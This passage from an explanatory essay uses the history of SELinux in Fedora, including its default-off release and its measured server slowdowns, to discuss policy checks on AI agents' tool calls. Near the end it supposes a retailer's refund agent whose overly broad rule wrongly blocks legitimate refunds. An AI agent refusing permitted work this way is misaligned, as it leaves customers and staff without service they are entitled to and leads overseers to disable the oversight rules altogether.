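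Linux avoided building a particular policy into its kernel. Wright and colleagues explain that mainstream operating systems hadn't adopted stronger access controls partly because security experts couldn't agree on the right kind. Their framework defined where the checks would happen and left the rules to separate modules.

Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by the software company Red Hat, had to choose specific security rules. Its second release, in May 2004, included SELinux but left it off by default over concerns about how much it disrupted ordinary use. The third release, six months later, turned SELinux on by default with a less strict policy that restricted selected network services and left most other programs alone.

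Fedora's experience supports the warning that people switch off overly broad early rules, but it also shows that a narrower policy can replace them quickly. A network service does a limited job, so its developers can list most of what it needs, while people use a desktop computer for almost anything. The retailer's refund agent is more like the network service, and a general assistant is more like the desktop.

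SELinux also slowed servers, which gave administrators another reason to leave it off. In tests by Wright and colleagues, a web server handled about 16% fewer connections per second with SELinux on a single processor, and 21% fewer on two. The hooks alone, without SELinux's rules, reduced the rate by 5% to 7%. Policy checks slow agents much less, because a check takes far less time than a language model needs to choose a tool call.

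Wrong refusals are a more likely reason for people to switch off an agent's rules. In their paper on security principles for agents, Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to avoid or disable overly burdensome controls, though they give no figures on how often this happens. At the retailer, if a rule blocked every refund for an order with a missing delivery date, staff would have to pay those refunds by hand, and a manager facing a long queue might turn off the whole policy instead of fixing one condition.
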